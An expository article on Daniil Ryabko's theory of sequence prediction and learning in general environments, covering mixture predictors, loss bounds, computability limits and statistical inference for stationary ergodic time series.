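# Daniil Ryabko's theory of prediction and learning in general environments

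## Ryabko's career and the problem he set out to solve

Daniil Ryabko is a learning theorist who studies what an observer can infer from a growing sequence of data while knowing almost nothing about the process behind it. Most statistical methods assume a model, for example that the observations are independent, and come with a proof that the method works if the model holds. Ryabko usually starts from the task and asks which assumptions make it possible. The tasks include forecasting a sequence, answering questions about stationary time series (series whose probabilistic law does not change over time) and choosing actions in an unknown environment that reacts to them.

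### Career

Ryabko earned his doctorate at Royal Holloway, University of London, with the thesis *On the flexibility of theoretical models for pattern recognition* (2005), written under the spelling Riabko. In March 2005 he gave a talk, "In what settings does a pattern recognition algorithm work?", to the *Theory Reading Group* at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute near Lugano. At IDSIA he worked with Marcus Hutter, and the two published together from 2006 to 2008. He then joined Inria, the French computer science institute, in Lille. He and Peter Grünwald of the Dutch institute CWI led Inria's *Non-parametric sequential prediction project*.

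On 19 December 2011 he defended his habilitation, a French qualification above the doctorate, with *Learnability in Problems of Sequential Inference*. Two short books followed, *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) and *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020). His page on the bibliography site dblp, updated in November 2025, lists nothing after 2020. A later paper outside learning theory, *Beauty beacon* (Ryabko, Vaca and Pazoca, 2023), simulates sexual selection in animals and gives his status at Inria as "on leave".

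The habilitation is the best single statement of the programme. It gathers papers on sequence prediction, hypothesis testing, classification and reinforcement learning, and in each field Ryabko asks "under which assumptions is inference possible?" He complains that researchers tend to pick models for which they already have mathematical tools, whether or not those models suit DNA, stock prices or network traffic. He wanted a theory that would let someone take any model and check whether the task can be solved under it.

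### Predictors and processes

In the prediction problem, an unknown process produces observations x_1, x_2, and so on, each from a finite set of outcomes. Before each observation, the forecaster must state a probability for every outcome. The data follow a process measure μ, a probability distribution over infinite sequences, which determines the probability μ(x_1, …, x_n) of every finite string. Each observation may depend on the past in any way. Deterministic sequences are included, since μ can give a single infinite sequence probability 1.

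The classical example comes from Laplace, who asked how sure one can be of tomorrow's sunrise after five thousand years without a single failure. He treated the days as independent trials with the same unknown chance of success. After k successes in n trials, his rule gives the next success the probability

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Five thousand years is about 1.83 million days, so the rule puts the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at about one in 1.83 million. If the trials are independent and the chance is constant, the forecasts converge to the true value with probability 1. Sunrises on different days are not independent, and Ryabko chose the example partly for that reason. Forecasters still use models they know to be false, because assuming them makes the proofs easy.

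A predictor, written ρ, is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation given the past. Like a data source, it is a process measure. For example, when a coin is tossed, Laplace's rule gives a first head probability 1/2, a second head 2/3 and a third 3/4, so it assigns the string of three heads the product, 1/4. The same multiplication gives a probability for every finite string, and these probabilities define a measure over infinite sequences. Because data sources and predictors are both process measures, Ryabko can treat the same set of measures either as possible sources of the data or as competing predictors.

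### Two standards of success

Ryabko mostly measures error by the KL loss, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the expected total log-loss, over n steps, of predicting with ρ instead of the true law μ:

L_n(μ,ρ) = E_μ log [ μ(x_1, …, x_n) / ρ(x_1, …, x_n) ],

where E_μ is the average over data from μ. The same number results from adding up, step by step, the expected divergence between the true and forecast probabilities of the next outcome. A predictor succeeds under this standard if L_n(μ,ρ)/n tends to zero.

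If a coin lands heads nine times in ten and a forecaster always predicts 50 percent, the loss is about 0.53 bits per flip (with logarithms to base 2), or 53 bits over a hundred flips, and the total keeps growing. Laplace's rule loses far less. It gives each string of n flips with k heads probability 1/[(n + 1)C(n,k)], where C(n,k) is the number of such strings. No coin of fixed bias can give such a string a probability above 1/C(n,k), so the ratio of the two probabilities is at most n + 1 and the total loss is at most log(n + 1), which is under 6.7 bits for a hundred flips. The loss per flip therefore tends to zero as n grows.

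Prediction in total variation is much stricter. It requires the forecast probabilities of all future events, however distant, to converge to the true ones. The measure of error after n observations is the largest gap over all events A,

sup_A | μ(A | x_1, …, x_n) − ρ(A | x_1, …, x_n) |,

and this gap must shrink to zero with μ-probability 1. Laplace's rule fails the test even on a fair coin. Consider the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly one half. A fair coin gives it probability 1. Laplace's rule amounts to spreading belief evenly over all possible biases, so it gives any single bias probability 0, before the data and after any amount of them. The gap stays at 1 forever, although the forecasts of the next flip become excellent. Ryabko points out that no other predictor meets this standard for all coins at once either, and he regards it as too strong for most practical purposes.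 Its value to him is that it makes the theory easier to work out.

### Why some assumption is necessary

No predictor succeeds on every process, even by the milder standard of KL loss. For any predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing at each step the outcome to which the predictor gives the lowest probability. With two possible outcomes, that probability is at most 1/2, so the predictor assigns the first n outcomes a combined probability of at most 2^(−n). The sequence is deterministic, so its true probability is 1, and the KL loss over those n outcomes is at least n bits. A predictor that ignored the data and always gave each outcome a probability of 1/2 would lose exactly n bits.

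The sequence that defeats a predictor can be simple. Against Laplace's rule, with ties going to heads, the construction alternates heads and tails forever, starting with heads. A predictor that took account of the previous flip would soon forecast this sequence almost perfectly, but it would fail on some other sequence.

Ryabko therefore begins with a set C of process measures, of any size or form, and distinguishes two ways of using it. In the realizable case, the true process belongs to C, and the predictor's loss should be small whichever member of C produces the data. In the non-realizable case, the true process may be anything, and C is a set of predictors to compete with. On data from μ, the regret of a predictor ρ against a member σ of C is the long-run value of [L_n(μ,ρ) − L_n(μ,σ)]/n, and it should be small even against the best σ. The non-realizable case covers models that are,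 in the words of Inria's project description, "wrong yet useful".

### Mixture predictors

One construction runs through nearly all of this work. A mixture predictor is a weighted sum of countably many process measures,

ρ = w_1 μ_1 + w_2 μ_2 + …,

with positive weights that sum to 1. In Bayesian terms the weights are a discrete prior. To forecast, multiply each weight by the probability that its component gave to the data so far, rescale the results to sum to 1, and average the components' forecasts with these new weights.

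Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.9, and each possibility starts with weight one half. The coin then lands heads three times in a row, which has probability 0.125 in the first case and 0.729 in the second. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.15 and 0.85, so the forecast probability of another head is 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.84.

The guarantee behind the method takes one line to prove. The mixture's probability for any string is at least w_k times the probability from component k, because that term is part of the sum. Hence, whatever process ν generates the data,

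L_n(ν,ρ) ≤ L_n(ν,μ_k) − log w_k.

With the two coins, the mixture's total loss over any number of flips is at most one bit more than the loss from picking the better coin at the start. Ryabko remarks that this bound takes some getting used to, since it depends only on the starting weight and not on the source of the data.

A countable mixture can also predict processes that are not in it. For example, a mixture of all coins whose chance of heads is rational can predict a coin whose chance is irrational. Some coin in the mixture is arbitrarily close to the true one, so its extra loss per flip is arbitrarily small, and the one-time loss of −log w_k goes to zero when averaged over the flips. Ryabko later proved that in the realizable case some countable mixture always does essentially as well as the best predictor of any kind.

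Before Ryabko's work, Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious mixture. It combines all computable process measures, meaning those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. There are only countably many programs, so one mixture can include all these measures, and the bound above shows that it predicts every one of them. But no program can calculate the mixture. If one could, choosing the least likely outcome at each step would produce a computable sequence on which the predictor fails, yet the mixture must succeed on all computable sequences. Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of a universal agent, relies on a mixture of this type. Ryabko also objects that predicting computable measures cannot be the final goal unless one accepts on philosophical grounds that all probabilities in the world are computable.

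### First steps away from independent data

Ryabko came to these questions from classification, also called pattern recognition, where a learner sees labeled objects and must label new ones. The standard theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Handwriting recognition is a textbook application, yet letters in a text depend heavily on one another, as when "u" usually follows "q". Ryabko addressed this mismatch at Royal Holloway in *Online Learning of Conditionally I.I.D. Data* (2004) and treated it fully in *Pattern Recognition for Conditionally Independent Data* (2006).

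In his model, the labels may follow any process, including a fixed sequence. Each object depends on the past only through its label, and the distribution of objects with a given label never changes. For example, a writer's handwritten "u" looks the same on average wherever it occurs, though its position in the text is far from random. Ryabko also requires the share of each label to stay above some positive threshold and assumes that each object determines its label without noise.

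The proof carries error bounds over from the i.i.d. case. It requires the learning method to have what Ryabko calls tolerance to data, meaning that reordering a large sample of n examples and removing or replacing up to about √(n log n) of them should rarely change the probability of error by much. The count of each label in an i.i.d. sample fluctuates by roughly √n, so reordering a sample with arbitrarily ordered labels and changing few of its examples can match it to a typical i.i.d. sample with the same label frequencies. A tolerant method therefore performs about equally well on both.

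Several classical methods pass this test. The expected error of the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest known object, still tends to zero. The same is true of partitioning rules, which divide the space into cells and take a majority vote in each, provided the cells shrink while the number of examples in each grows. Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the function in a class that makes the fewest errors on the sample, keeps its finite-sample guarantees when the class has finite VC dimension. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.) These guarantees weaken as the rarest label becomes rarer.

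Ryabko also gave counterexamples to show that the conditions matter. One is a contrived classifier that gives wrong answers only when the two labels are almost exactly balanced in the sample. Such a balance becomes ever less likely on i.i.d. data, but if the labels alternate, the classifier is wrong every time after the first step. In another, the nearest-neighbour rule fails when one label appears at ever longer intervals. By the time that label returns, there are so many objects with the common label that the new object's nearest neighbour is probably one of them.

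This was a limited departure from independence. The dependence between labels can be arbitrarily strong, but the classifier does not use it, whereas the goal in sequence prediction is to learn such dependence.

### When the learner must be a program

In his early papers, Ryabko also studied learners that have to be computer programs. In *On computability of pattern recognition problems* (2005), whose preprint is titled "On sample complexity for computational pattern recognition", he assumed that the target rule, which labels the objects, is computable as well. He put no limit on time or memory and counted only training examples.

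If the learner doesn't have to be computable, it can learn from a number of examples that grows linearly with the length of the target program. It does this by choosing the shortest program that agrees with all the examples. There are at most about 2^k programs of length k, so the VC dimension of this class is at most about k, and the linear bound follows from standard theory. But no computer can carry out this search in general.

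For computable learners, the number of examples needed grows faster than any computable function of the target program's length. Let β be any computable function, such as β(k) = 2^k or a tower of exponentials. Then for any computable learner and every large enough k, there is a target program of length at most k for which the learner needs more than β(k) examples to reduce its error to 5 percent. This holds even in active learning, where the learner chooses its examples.

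Ryabko proved this using data compression. He treated a string of m bits as a table of labels for m objects. If a computable learner could recover 95 percent of the table from √m well-chosen examples, then those examples and a list of corrections would describe the whole string in fewer than m bits. A learner with a computable bound on the number of examples it needs would therefore give a compressor that shortens every long string that a sufficiently short program can generate. No computable compressor can do this, no matter how short the programs must be relative to the strings.

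The number of examples needed is still finite for each program length, at least for some learners. Even a learner that memorises its examples and answers 0 for everything else needs only finitely many, because programs of bounded length cover only finitely many object sizes. But there is no computable way to determine how many examples are enough. Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, let the learner determine when to stop. A computable learner can then learn every computable classifier, but no bound on the number of examples holds for all distributions of the data. Soloveichik attributed this entirely to the requirement that the learner be computable.

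In his habilitation, Ryabko compared the result with its counterpart in sequence prediction. An uncomputable predictor can forecast any computable deterministic sequence with a number of errors at most linear in the length of the program that generates it. But every computable predictor errs at every step on some computable sequence, which can be constructed by reversing the predictor's guesses.

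## Which processes can be predicted, and when mixtures are enough

For any source of data, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any component by at most −log w_k, where w_k is the component's starting weight. For a component with weight 1/1024, this mixture bound is 10 bits, whether the sequence has a hundred observations or a billion. The bound can therefore cover every member of a countable model set, because a mixture can include them all. But most interesting sets are uncountable, and a countable mixture over such a set must leave out nearly every member.

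In *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, Ryabko (2009) asked when a well-chosen countable selection of processes is still enough for prediction. He wanted an answer for arbitrary sets partly because an exploring agent changes how its environment behaves, so methods built for stationary data do not carry over. The answer depends on the measure of error and on whether the true process belongs to the set.

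### Prediction in total variation

A predictor ρ predicts μ in total variation exactly when μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ρ, which means that every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ρ. Blackwell and Dubins proved one direction of this equivalence in 1962, and Kalai and Lehrer proved the other in 1994.

This explains why no predictor meets the standard for all biased coins. For each p between 0 and 1, let T_p be the set of sequences whose long-run share of heads is p. The coin with bias p gives T_p probability 1, so a predictor for all coins would have to give every T_p positive probability. But these sets do not overlap, so for each n, at most n of them can have probability 1/n or more. Therefore only countably many can have positive probability, and there are uncountably many biases.

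Ryabko showed that a set of processes has a predictor in total variation exactly when it is separable, meaning that it contains a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every member. The distance between two processes is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Any mixture over such a subset with positive weights is a predictor. To see why, suppose a process μ in the set gives an event probability ε > 0. Some component of the mixture is less than ε/2 away from μ, so it gives the event probability more than ε/2, and the mixture gives the event positive probability too. The set of coins is not separable because any two different coins are at distance 1.

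The realizable and non-realizable cases are also equivalent under total variation. In his 2020 book on mixture predictors, Ryabko proves that the error of any predictor on any source converges to either 0 or 1. A predictor that succeeds on every member of a set therefore also does as well as the best member on any other source.

### KL loss when the model contains the truth

The milder KL loss admits far larger sets, and the argument from absolute continuity no longer works. The 2009 paper proved that if some predictor's loss per step vanishes on every member of C, then so does that of some mixture over C. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, dropped the requirement that the loss can vanish. Both results concern only the limit, and a mixture could still have been very poor at every finite time. Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*,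 ruled this out. For any set C and any rival predictor ρ, there is a mixture ν over C such that

L_n(μ,ν) ≤ L_n(μ,ρ) + 8 log n + O(log log n)

for every μ in C and every n. Over a million observations the leading term is about 160 bits. The theorem places no conditions on C.

The proof selects components separately for each length n. For a member μ and the rival ρ, we sort all strings of that length into narrow bands by the ratio μ/ρ. Strings with a ratio below 1/n hardly matter, since μ gives them a combined probability of at most 1/n.

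In a band where the ratio is about 2^b, we first choose the member whose strings in the band have the largest total probability under ρ, then the member that adds the most probability not yet covered, and so on. These additions do not overlap and never increase, so the l-th has ρ-probability at most 1/l. After l choices, any member's uncovered strings in the band have total ρ-probability at most 1/l, so their probability under that member is at most about 2^b/l. About 2^b choices, times a factor polynomial in n, are therefore enough to cover almost all of each member's probability in the band.

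A component that late in the list has a weight of roughly 2^(−b), which adds b bits to the loss. But it also gives the strings it covers about 2^b times the probability that ρ does, which reduces the loss by b bits. These two effects cancel, leaving only logarithmic terms. One log n comes from the weights on the different lengths, two from those on the different numbers of bands, four from positions in the lists and one from the cutoff at 1/n.

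### The lower bound and the missing algorithm

Ryabko uses an example to show that some extra loss is unavoidable. C is the set of binary sequences that contain only 0s from some point on, and the rival predictor is a fair coin, which loses exactly n bits on n observations. Because C is countable, a mixture's loss on any fixed sequence in C stays bounded, but at a given time the mixture can still be worse than the coin on some sequence.

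C contains 2^n sequences whose last 1 is at position n + 1. The mixture can divide among them only the weight ε that it has not put on sequences whose last 1 comes earlier, so it gives the first n + 1 symbols of at least one of them probability at most ε·2^(−n). On those symbols, the mixture loses at least n + log(1/ε) bits and the coin loses n + 1. As n grows, ε tends to zero, so the mixture's excess loss has no upper bound.

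However, the excess may grow arbitrarily slowly, which leaves a wide gap between it and the general bound of 8 log n. This gap matters for simple models such as biased coins, where the best achievable total loss is only about half of log n, so an extra 8 log n would be sixteen times as large. The known optimal predictors for coins are Bayesian, so the general bound is far from tight there. Ryabko left open whether the log n term is necessary.

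Ryabko considered the open problem of how to find the mixture more important. The theorem proves that good components and weights exist but gives no algorithm for finding them. Its construction starts from another predictor that is already good and searches all of C for the best member at each step. Even after the components are chosen, careless weights can make the mixture predict badly. In an example from the book, component k predicts k zeros followed by ones forever, and the data are all zeros. Over the first thousand steps, the mixture loses under 11 bits with weights proportional to 1/k², but 999 bits with weights 2^(−k).

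It is also hard to tell in advance whether the loss can vanish. For KL loss, Ryabko knew of no criterion as complete as separability is for total variation, but he gives a sufficient condition. For each string of length n, take the highest probability that any member of C gives it, and let c_n be the sum of these maxima over all strings. Some predictor then has a total loss of at most log c_n + 2 log n + 1 bits on every member. For coins, c_n is at most n + 1, so the loss per step vanishes. For the set of all deterministic binary sequences, c_n is 2^n and the bound is useless, since no predictor's loss per step vanishes on all of them. But c_n is also 2^n for the sequences that are eventually all zeros, which are easy to predict in the long run, so the condition is not necessary.

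### When the error cannot vanish

The theorem also covers sets on which every predictor keeps making errors. Ryabko illustrates this with all binary sequences whose long-run share of 1s is 1/3, each treated as a separate deterministic process. A coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3 loses

h(1/3) = (1/3) log 3 + (2/3) log(3/2) ≈ 0.918 bits per step

on each of them. No predictor can guarantee less, because that coin itself produces such sequences with probability 1, and no forecast of its tosses has a lower expected loss.

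A mixture of countably many of these sequences does just as well. Each component predicts a single sequence with certainty and fails completely at the first mismatch. But there are only about 2^(0.918n) strings of length n in which the share of 1s is close to 1/3. For each length n = 2, 4, 8 and so on, the mixture includes one sequence from the set beginning with each such string, all with equal weights. Whichever of these sequences generates the data, some component agrees with the data so far, and its weight of about 2^(−0.918n) corresponds to a loss of about 0.918 bits per step.

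More realistic examples combine predictable and unpredictable parts. A process may follow a simple law between abrupt changes at arbitrary times, or be predictable only after certain events, such as a fall in price. Ryabko argues that sets of such processes deserve more attention, since most of the literature covers only cases where the loss can vanish.

### When the truth lies outside the model

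In the non-realizable case, where the members of C are only experts to compete with, mixtures can fail. The proof in Ryabko's book uses three letters, 0, 1 and 2. For a fixed p below one half, C contains one expert for each sequence x of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s converges to p at a certain rate. While the data agree with x, the expert assigns probability p to 1 and 1 − p to 0. After the first disagreement, it always forecasts 2 with certainty.

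If the data are the sequence x, the matching expert loses h(p) bits per step, where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). A coin with bias p loses the same amount on every such x, and its predictions don't depend on x. Mixing this coin with a predictor for sequences that end in 2s and one that gives all three letters equal probability makes the regret vanish on every source.

A Bayesian combination of the experts must also identify x. Let W(x_1, …, x_n) be the prior weight of the experts whose sequences begin with the data. All other experts give the data probability zero, so the combination assigns the data the coin's probability times W. Its loss is therefore the coin's loss plus −log W. On sequences generated by the coin, the coin's loss averages h(p) per step. The −log W term also averages at least h(p) per step, because W is a probability distribution over strings and no distribution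 has a lower average loss on the coin's output than the coin's own. Every Bayesian combination therefore averages at least 2h(p) per step.

With p = 1/3, the good predictor loses 0.918 bits per step, while the Bayesian predictors lose at least 1.837 on average. Giving the three letters equal probability would lose only 1.585. Sequences of the same kind caused no difficulty in the realizable case, where each component gave its own sequence probability 1 and the only loss came from the prior weight. Here the expert's forecasts are less certain, so they lose h(p) bits per step, and finding the expert adds another h(p).

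Ryabko argues that any scheme that penalises experts in order to choose among them would run into this problem, not only Bayesian methods. The example is contrived, though, and it needs an uncountable set of experts. For countably many experts, the mixture bound keeps the regret against each one below a constant. A mixture also achieves vanishing regret against some uncountable sets, such as the set of all finite-memory processes, in which the next outcome depends only on a fixed number of previous ones.

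### The middle case

Ryabko also studied a problem between these two, which he called the middle case. The true process may lie outside C, but some member of C must predict it with vanishing loss. The task is to find one predictor that succeeds on every such process. Forecasters usually hope to be in this situation, with a model that is false but predicts well enough. If any predictor can do this for a given C, then some mixture over C can too, although Ryabko proved this only in the limit, without a finite-time bound.

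In 1988, Boris Ryabko constructed a predictor for all stationary processes, which solves the realizable case. In 2011, Daniil Ryabko showed that no predictor has vanishing regret against them, which rules out the non-realizable case. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary…*, proved that the middle case is also impossible: no predictor works for every process that some stationary predictor predicts with asymptotic accuracy.

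They show that for every deterministic sequence x, some stationary process predicts it. The construction uses a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one, with states 1, 2, 3 and so on. From state j it moves to j + 1 with probability j²/(j + 1)² and otherwise returns to state 1. The probability of climbing n steps from state 1 without a return is the product of the first n of these probabilities, 1/(n + 1)². This shrinks fast enough that the average time between returns is finite, so the chain has a stationary distribution, in which state 1 has probability 6/π², or about 0.61.

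Let state j output x_j, the j-th symbol of the sequence. If the chain starts in state 1 and keeps climbing, its output is x. The stationary process therefore gives the first n symbols of x a probability of at least 0.6/(n + 1)². Its total loss on x is at most 2 log(n + 1) + 0.74 bits, which is under 21 bits for a thousand symbols. The loss per symbol tends to zero, so a solution to the middle case would have to predict every deterministic sequence, which no predictor can do.

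This proof uses hidden Markov chains, in which an observer sees the outputs but not the states, with infinitely many states. The middle case does have a solution when the number of states is finite.

### When one process predicts another

The mixture bound relies on a simple relation between two process measures, namely that ρ gives every string at least a constant times the probability that μ gives it. Ryabko and Hutter weakened this relation in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures* (2007) and *Predicting Non-stationary Processes* (2008), whose results Ryabko presents in his book. They let the constant shrink with time and required only that

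ρ(x_1, …, x_n) ≥ c_n μ(x_1, …, x_n)

for every string. Laplace's rule, for instance, satisfies this for every biased coin with c_n = 1/(n + 1).

The expected loss L_n(μ,ρ) is then at most log(1/c_n). So ρ predicts μ in KL loss whenever c_n decreases more slowly than exponentially, and neither process has to be stationary. If c_n meets the stronger condition that the sum of (log(1/c_n))²/n² over all n is finite, the average error on the observed sequence also goes to zero with probability 1. Any c_n that decreases polynomially meets this condition.

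However, only a c_n that stays above some positive constant guarantees accuracy at every step. Suppose the data are all 1s, and ρ forecasts 1 with certainty except at increasingly rare steps, where it gives probability 1/2. By spacing these steps widely enough, we can make c_n shrink as slowly as we like, but the errors never stop.

Ryabko and Hutter also asked whether a good predictor stays good when mixed half and half with an arbitrary process χ. Under expected KL loss it does, and mixing adds at most one bit to the total loss. Prediction in total variation is also preserved, but step-by-step accuracy can be lost. Suppose the data are again all 1s, and ρ gives 1 the probability n/(n + 1) at step n. The process χ gives 1 a probability of 1 except at steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the probability is only 1/√n. Between these steps χ predicts better than ρ, so it gains almost all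 the weight in the mixture. At step 65,536 the mixture therefore gives 1 a probability of about 0.6 percent, whereas ρ alone gives over 99.99 percent.

Mixing a predictor ρ with another predictor χ can even make the average absolute error much worse. This error is the average difference between forecast and true probabilities. Suppose the data come from a fair coin, and ρ is correct except at rare steps where it gives heads probability zero. The first time heads comes up at such a step, ρ's weight in the mixture becomes zero and stays there. If χ is a coin with bias 1/3, the mixture's forecasts are wrong from then on. Proofs in the theory of mixtures need a loss that stays small when a good predictor is mixed with another, so this example limits how far the theory can extend.

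### Ryabko's advice on choosing a model

Ryabko uses the contrast between the realizable and non-realizable cases to recommend enlarging a model until it is certain to contain the true process, even if the best achievable error then never vanishes. Some mixture over the enlarged model is guaranteed to be nearly optimal, whereas every combination of the members of a smaller model that excludes the true process may be useless. If part of a process is completely unknown, he suggests allowing that part to be any sequence and using a fair coin as the prior over it.

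The advice applies most strongly to large, uncountable models. A forecaster with a finite or countable list of experts can safely mix them without assuming that any of them is correct. Enlarging a model also weakens the guarantee, because the rival predictors get worse. At the extreme, a model that allows every binary sequence certainly contains the truth, but its best guaranteed loss is one bit per step, which is no better than ignoring the data.

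Ryabko concedes that modelling may become harder. The modeller has to decide which aspects of the data are regular and which to leave arbitrary, and then find a suitable prior. The 2020 book gives no general method for finding one.

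## What can be learned from stationary time series, and what cannot

The set of stationary processes is broad enough to model data about which a statistician knows almost nothing, and Boris Ryabko's 1988 predictor can forecast all of them. In a 2019 book on stationary time series, Daniil Ryabko asks what else can be learned from the data, for example whether two samples have the same source or when the source of a recording changed.

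A stationary process is ergodic if the frequency of every finite word, such as 0 or 011010, converges with probability 1 to the word's probability. Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, as if an ergodic process were picked at random and only that one were run. An observer of a single sequence sees only the output of the process picked, so Ryabko loses little generality by assuming ergodicity.

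Ryabko favours stationarity because people can judge from the application whether it is plausible, even when the data are heavily dependent. It also gives statistical tests a broad alternative hypothesis. For example, a test can separate i.i.d. data from all other stationary ergodic processes. Without such a restriction, no test can separate even independent Gaussian data from all other processes, because one of those produces exactly the observed data with certainty.

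### The distributional distance

Most of the book's methods rely on one measure of how far apart two processes are. For processes with finitely many possible symbols, the distributional distance is

d(ρ_1,ρ_2) = Σ_k w_k Σ_B | ρ_1(B) − ρ_2(B) |, with w_k = 1/(k(k + 1)),

where the inner sum runs over all words B of length k. The weights sum to 1, so the distance is between 0 and 2, and it is 0 only if the processes are identical. To estimate it from two samples, replace each probability with the word's frequency.

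The samples 0101 and 0011 each have two 0s and two 1s, so single symbols add nothing to the estimated distance between them. The first sample contains the pairs 01, 10 and 01, and the second contains 00, 01 and 11. Each of the four possible pairs differs in frequency by 1/3, for a total of 4/3, and multiplying by the weight 1/6 gives about 0.22. The samples share no words of three or four symbols, so these lengths add 2/12 and 2/20, bringing the estimate to about 0.49. If the two patterns repeat forever from random starting points, the true distance is 5/6, or about 0.83. Nearly half of that comes from words of five or more symbols, which are too long to appear in these samples.

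As the samples grow, the estimate converges to the true distance between any two stationary ergodic processes. This is because the total weight of words beyond some length is negligible, and the frequency of each of the finitely many remaining words converges. A program can compute the estimate in little more than linear time by ignoring words much longer than log n, which rarely occur twice in n symbols. For real-valued data, Ryabko divides the space into ever finer cells and counts how often the data fall into each.

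In 1990, Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss proved that no estimator of the d̄-distance (read "d-bar") works for all stationary ergodic processes. The d̄-distance between two processes is the smallest share of mismatched symbols they can have when run side by side, with any dependence allowed between them. Ryabko's results are possible because the distributional distance is weaker than the d̄-distance and so easier to estimate.

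### Why no amount of data settles "same or different"

The estimate converges, but with no guaranteed speed. Consider a sequence that starts with 0 or 1 at random and then switches symbol at each step with probability one in a million. It is stationary and ergodic, and in the long run half its symbols are 0s. Yet a sample of a thousand symbols is constant with probability 99.9 percent. If we take two independent samples, the probability that one is all 0s and the other all 1s is therefore almost one half. In that case their estimated distance is almost 2, although they come from the same source. A longer sample solves the problem for this process, but for any sample length there is a process that switches too rarely.

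With i.i.d. data, a statistician can calculate how large a distance chance alone would produce at each sample size and use that as a threshold. Without a bound on the speed of convergence, the statistician cannot calculate such a threshold. *An impossibility result for process discrimination* (Ryabko, 2008) proves that no other method can tell whether two samples have the same source either, even if its answer only has to be correct with probability approaching 1 as the samples grow.

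The theorem holds even for B-processes, a much smaller class than the stationary ergodic processes. A process is a B-process if aperiodic stationary ergodic Markov processes with finite memory can approximate it arbitrarily closely in d̄-distance.

The proof takes any procedure assumed to be consistent and constructs a process for which the procedure's answer never stops changing. The process runs on a chain with states 0, 1, 2, ..., each outputting a fixed symbol. At each step the chain returns to state 0 with a high probability δ and otherwise moves to the next state.

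At first, every state outputs 1. Two samples then contain only 1s, and at some time t_0 the procedure must answer "same" with high probability. A chain that starts at 0 cannot have reached the higher states by then, so their outputs do not matter yet. If these states output 0 in one version of the process and still output 1 in another, the two versions are different processes, so given one sample from each, the procedure must answer "different" by some later time t_1.

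Ryabko then combines the two versions into a single process. A fair coin flip sets a switch that makes the higher states output either 0s or 1s. The switch stays fixed until the chain passes a reset state too high to reach by t_1. In two independent runs the switches differ with probability 1/2, and the samples then look as if they came from the two different versions. The procedure therefore outputs "different" at t_1 about half the time. But both samples come from one process, so the procedure must return to "same" by some time t_2.

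Repeating the construction with further switches higher up gives a single B-process in the limit. With δ = 0.99, the construction can make the probability of the answer "different" on two samples from this process drop below 3 percent and rise above 48 percent infinitely often. The same proof rules out a procedure that decides only whether the symbol 0 has the same probability in both processes.

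Ornstein and Weiss showed that the d̄-distance can be estimated consistently for B-processes, but an estimate that converges to the true distance is not enough to determine whether that distance is zero.

### Problems that need only comparisons

Some problems require only deciding which of two distances is smaller. Suppose samples x and y come from different processes, and a third sample z comes from one of the two. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Nonparametric Statistical Inference for Ergodic Processes*, match z to whichever sample is closer in estimated distance. As the samples grow, one estimated distance tends to zero and the other to a positive number, so with probability 1 the method makes only finitely many errors.

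The same idea extends to clustering, where the task is to group N samples by the process that generated them. If the number of processes κ is known, the algorithm takes the first sample as a centre and repeatedly adds the sample farthest from all existing centres until there are κ of them. It then assigns every other sample to its nearest centre. This takes about κN distance calculations, or about 300 for a hundred samples and three clusters, compared with 4,950 for all pairs.

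To see why it works, let Δ be the smallest distance between two of the processes. Once every sample is within Δ/4 of its own process, samples from the same process are less than Δ/2 apart and samples from different processes are more than Δ/2 apart. The centres then all come from different processes, and every other sample joins the right one. The samples may depend on one another in any way. The number of samples stays fixed, and the length of the shortest one must grow.

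In *Clustering processes* (2010), Ryabko proposed this kind of consistency as a basic check for any algorithm that clusters sequences. The k-means method is consistent in this sense if the starting centres are chosen by the farthest-point rule, but not if they are chosen at random. He later worked with Azadeh Khaleghi, Jérémie Mary and Philippe Preux on an online version of the problem, in which new samples keep arriving while old ones grow. Some of the κ processes may not have appeared yet, so the algorithm averages clusterings based on different numbers of samples.

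Comparisons can also locate a change in a single recording. The method calculates the distance between the parts before and after every possible split, except those near the ends, and chooses the split with the largest distance. If the first half of a long recording repeats 01 and the second half repeats 0011, a split in the middle gives a distance of about 0.83. With a split at one quarter, a third of the later part still follows the first pattern, which reduces the distance to about 0.56. An earlier method by Carlstein and Lele (1993) required a change in the frequencies of single values, but in this example 0 and 1 are equally frequent in both halves.

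The estimated position, measured as a fraction of the recording's length, converges to the true one, although the error in time steps may keep growing. Each segment must take up a fixed share of the recording, because the early part of a sample can be arbitrarily unrepresentative.

*Multiple Change Point Estimation in Stationary Ergodic Time Series* (2012), by Khaleghi and Ryabko, gives an algorithm for locating several changes when their number and a minimum distance between them are known. The algorithm cuts the recording into pieces with at most one change each and finds the best split in every piece. It then scores each piece by the distance between its halves and keeps the splits from the highest-scoring pieces, as many as there are changes. A more elaborate version combines estimates for different minimum distances, so it does not need the true one.

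### When the number is unknown

These methods do not work if the number of clusters or changes is unknown. Deciding whether two samples form one cluster or two is the same problem as deciding whether they have the same source, which is impossible in this setting. For the same reason, a recording with no change cannot be told apart from one with a single change.

Under the stronger assumption that the statistician knows a bound on how fast frequencies converge, as with i.i.d. data, a consistent clustering algorithm exists even when the number of clusters is unknown.

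Change points can be estimated in two ways when their number is unknown, provided a minimum distance between them is known. The first is to produce a ranked list of candidates. If there are κ changes, the first κ entries converge to the true positions, but the list doesn't show how many entries to keep. The second way also finds the correct number of changes, given enough data, but it requires the number of different processes to be known. For example, if two authors wrote many alternating parts of a text, the algorithm lists all candidate changes and sorts the resulting segments into two clusters. It then identifies a change of author wherever neighboring segments belong to different clusters.

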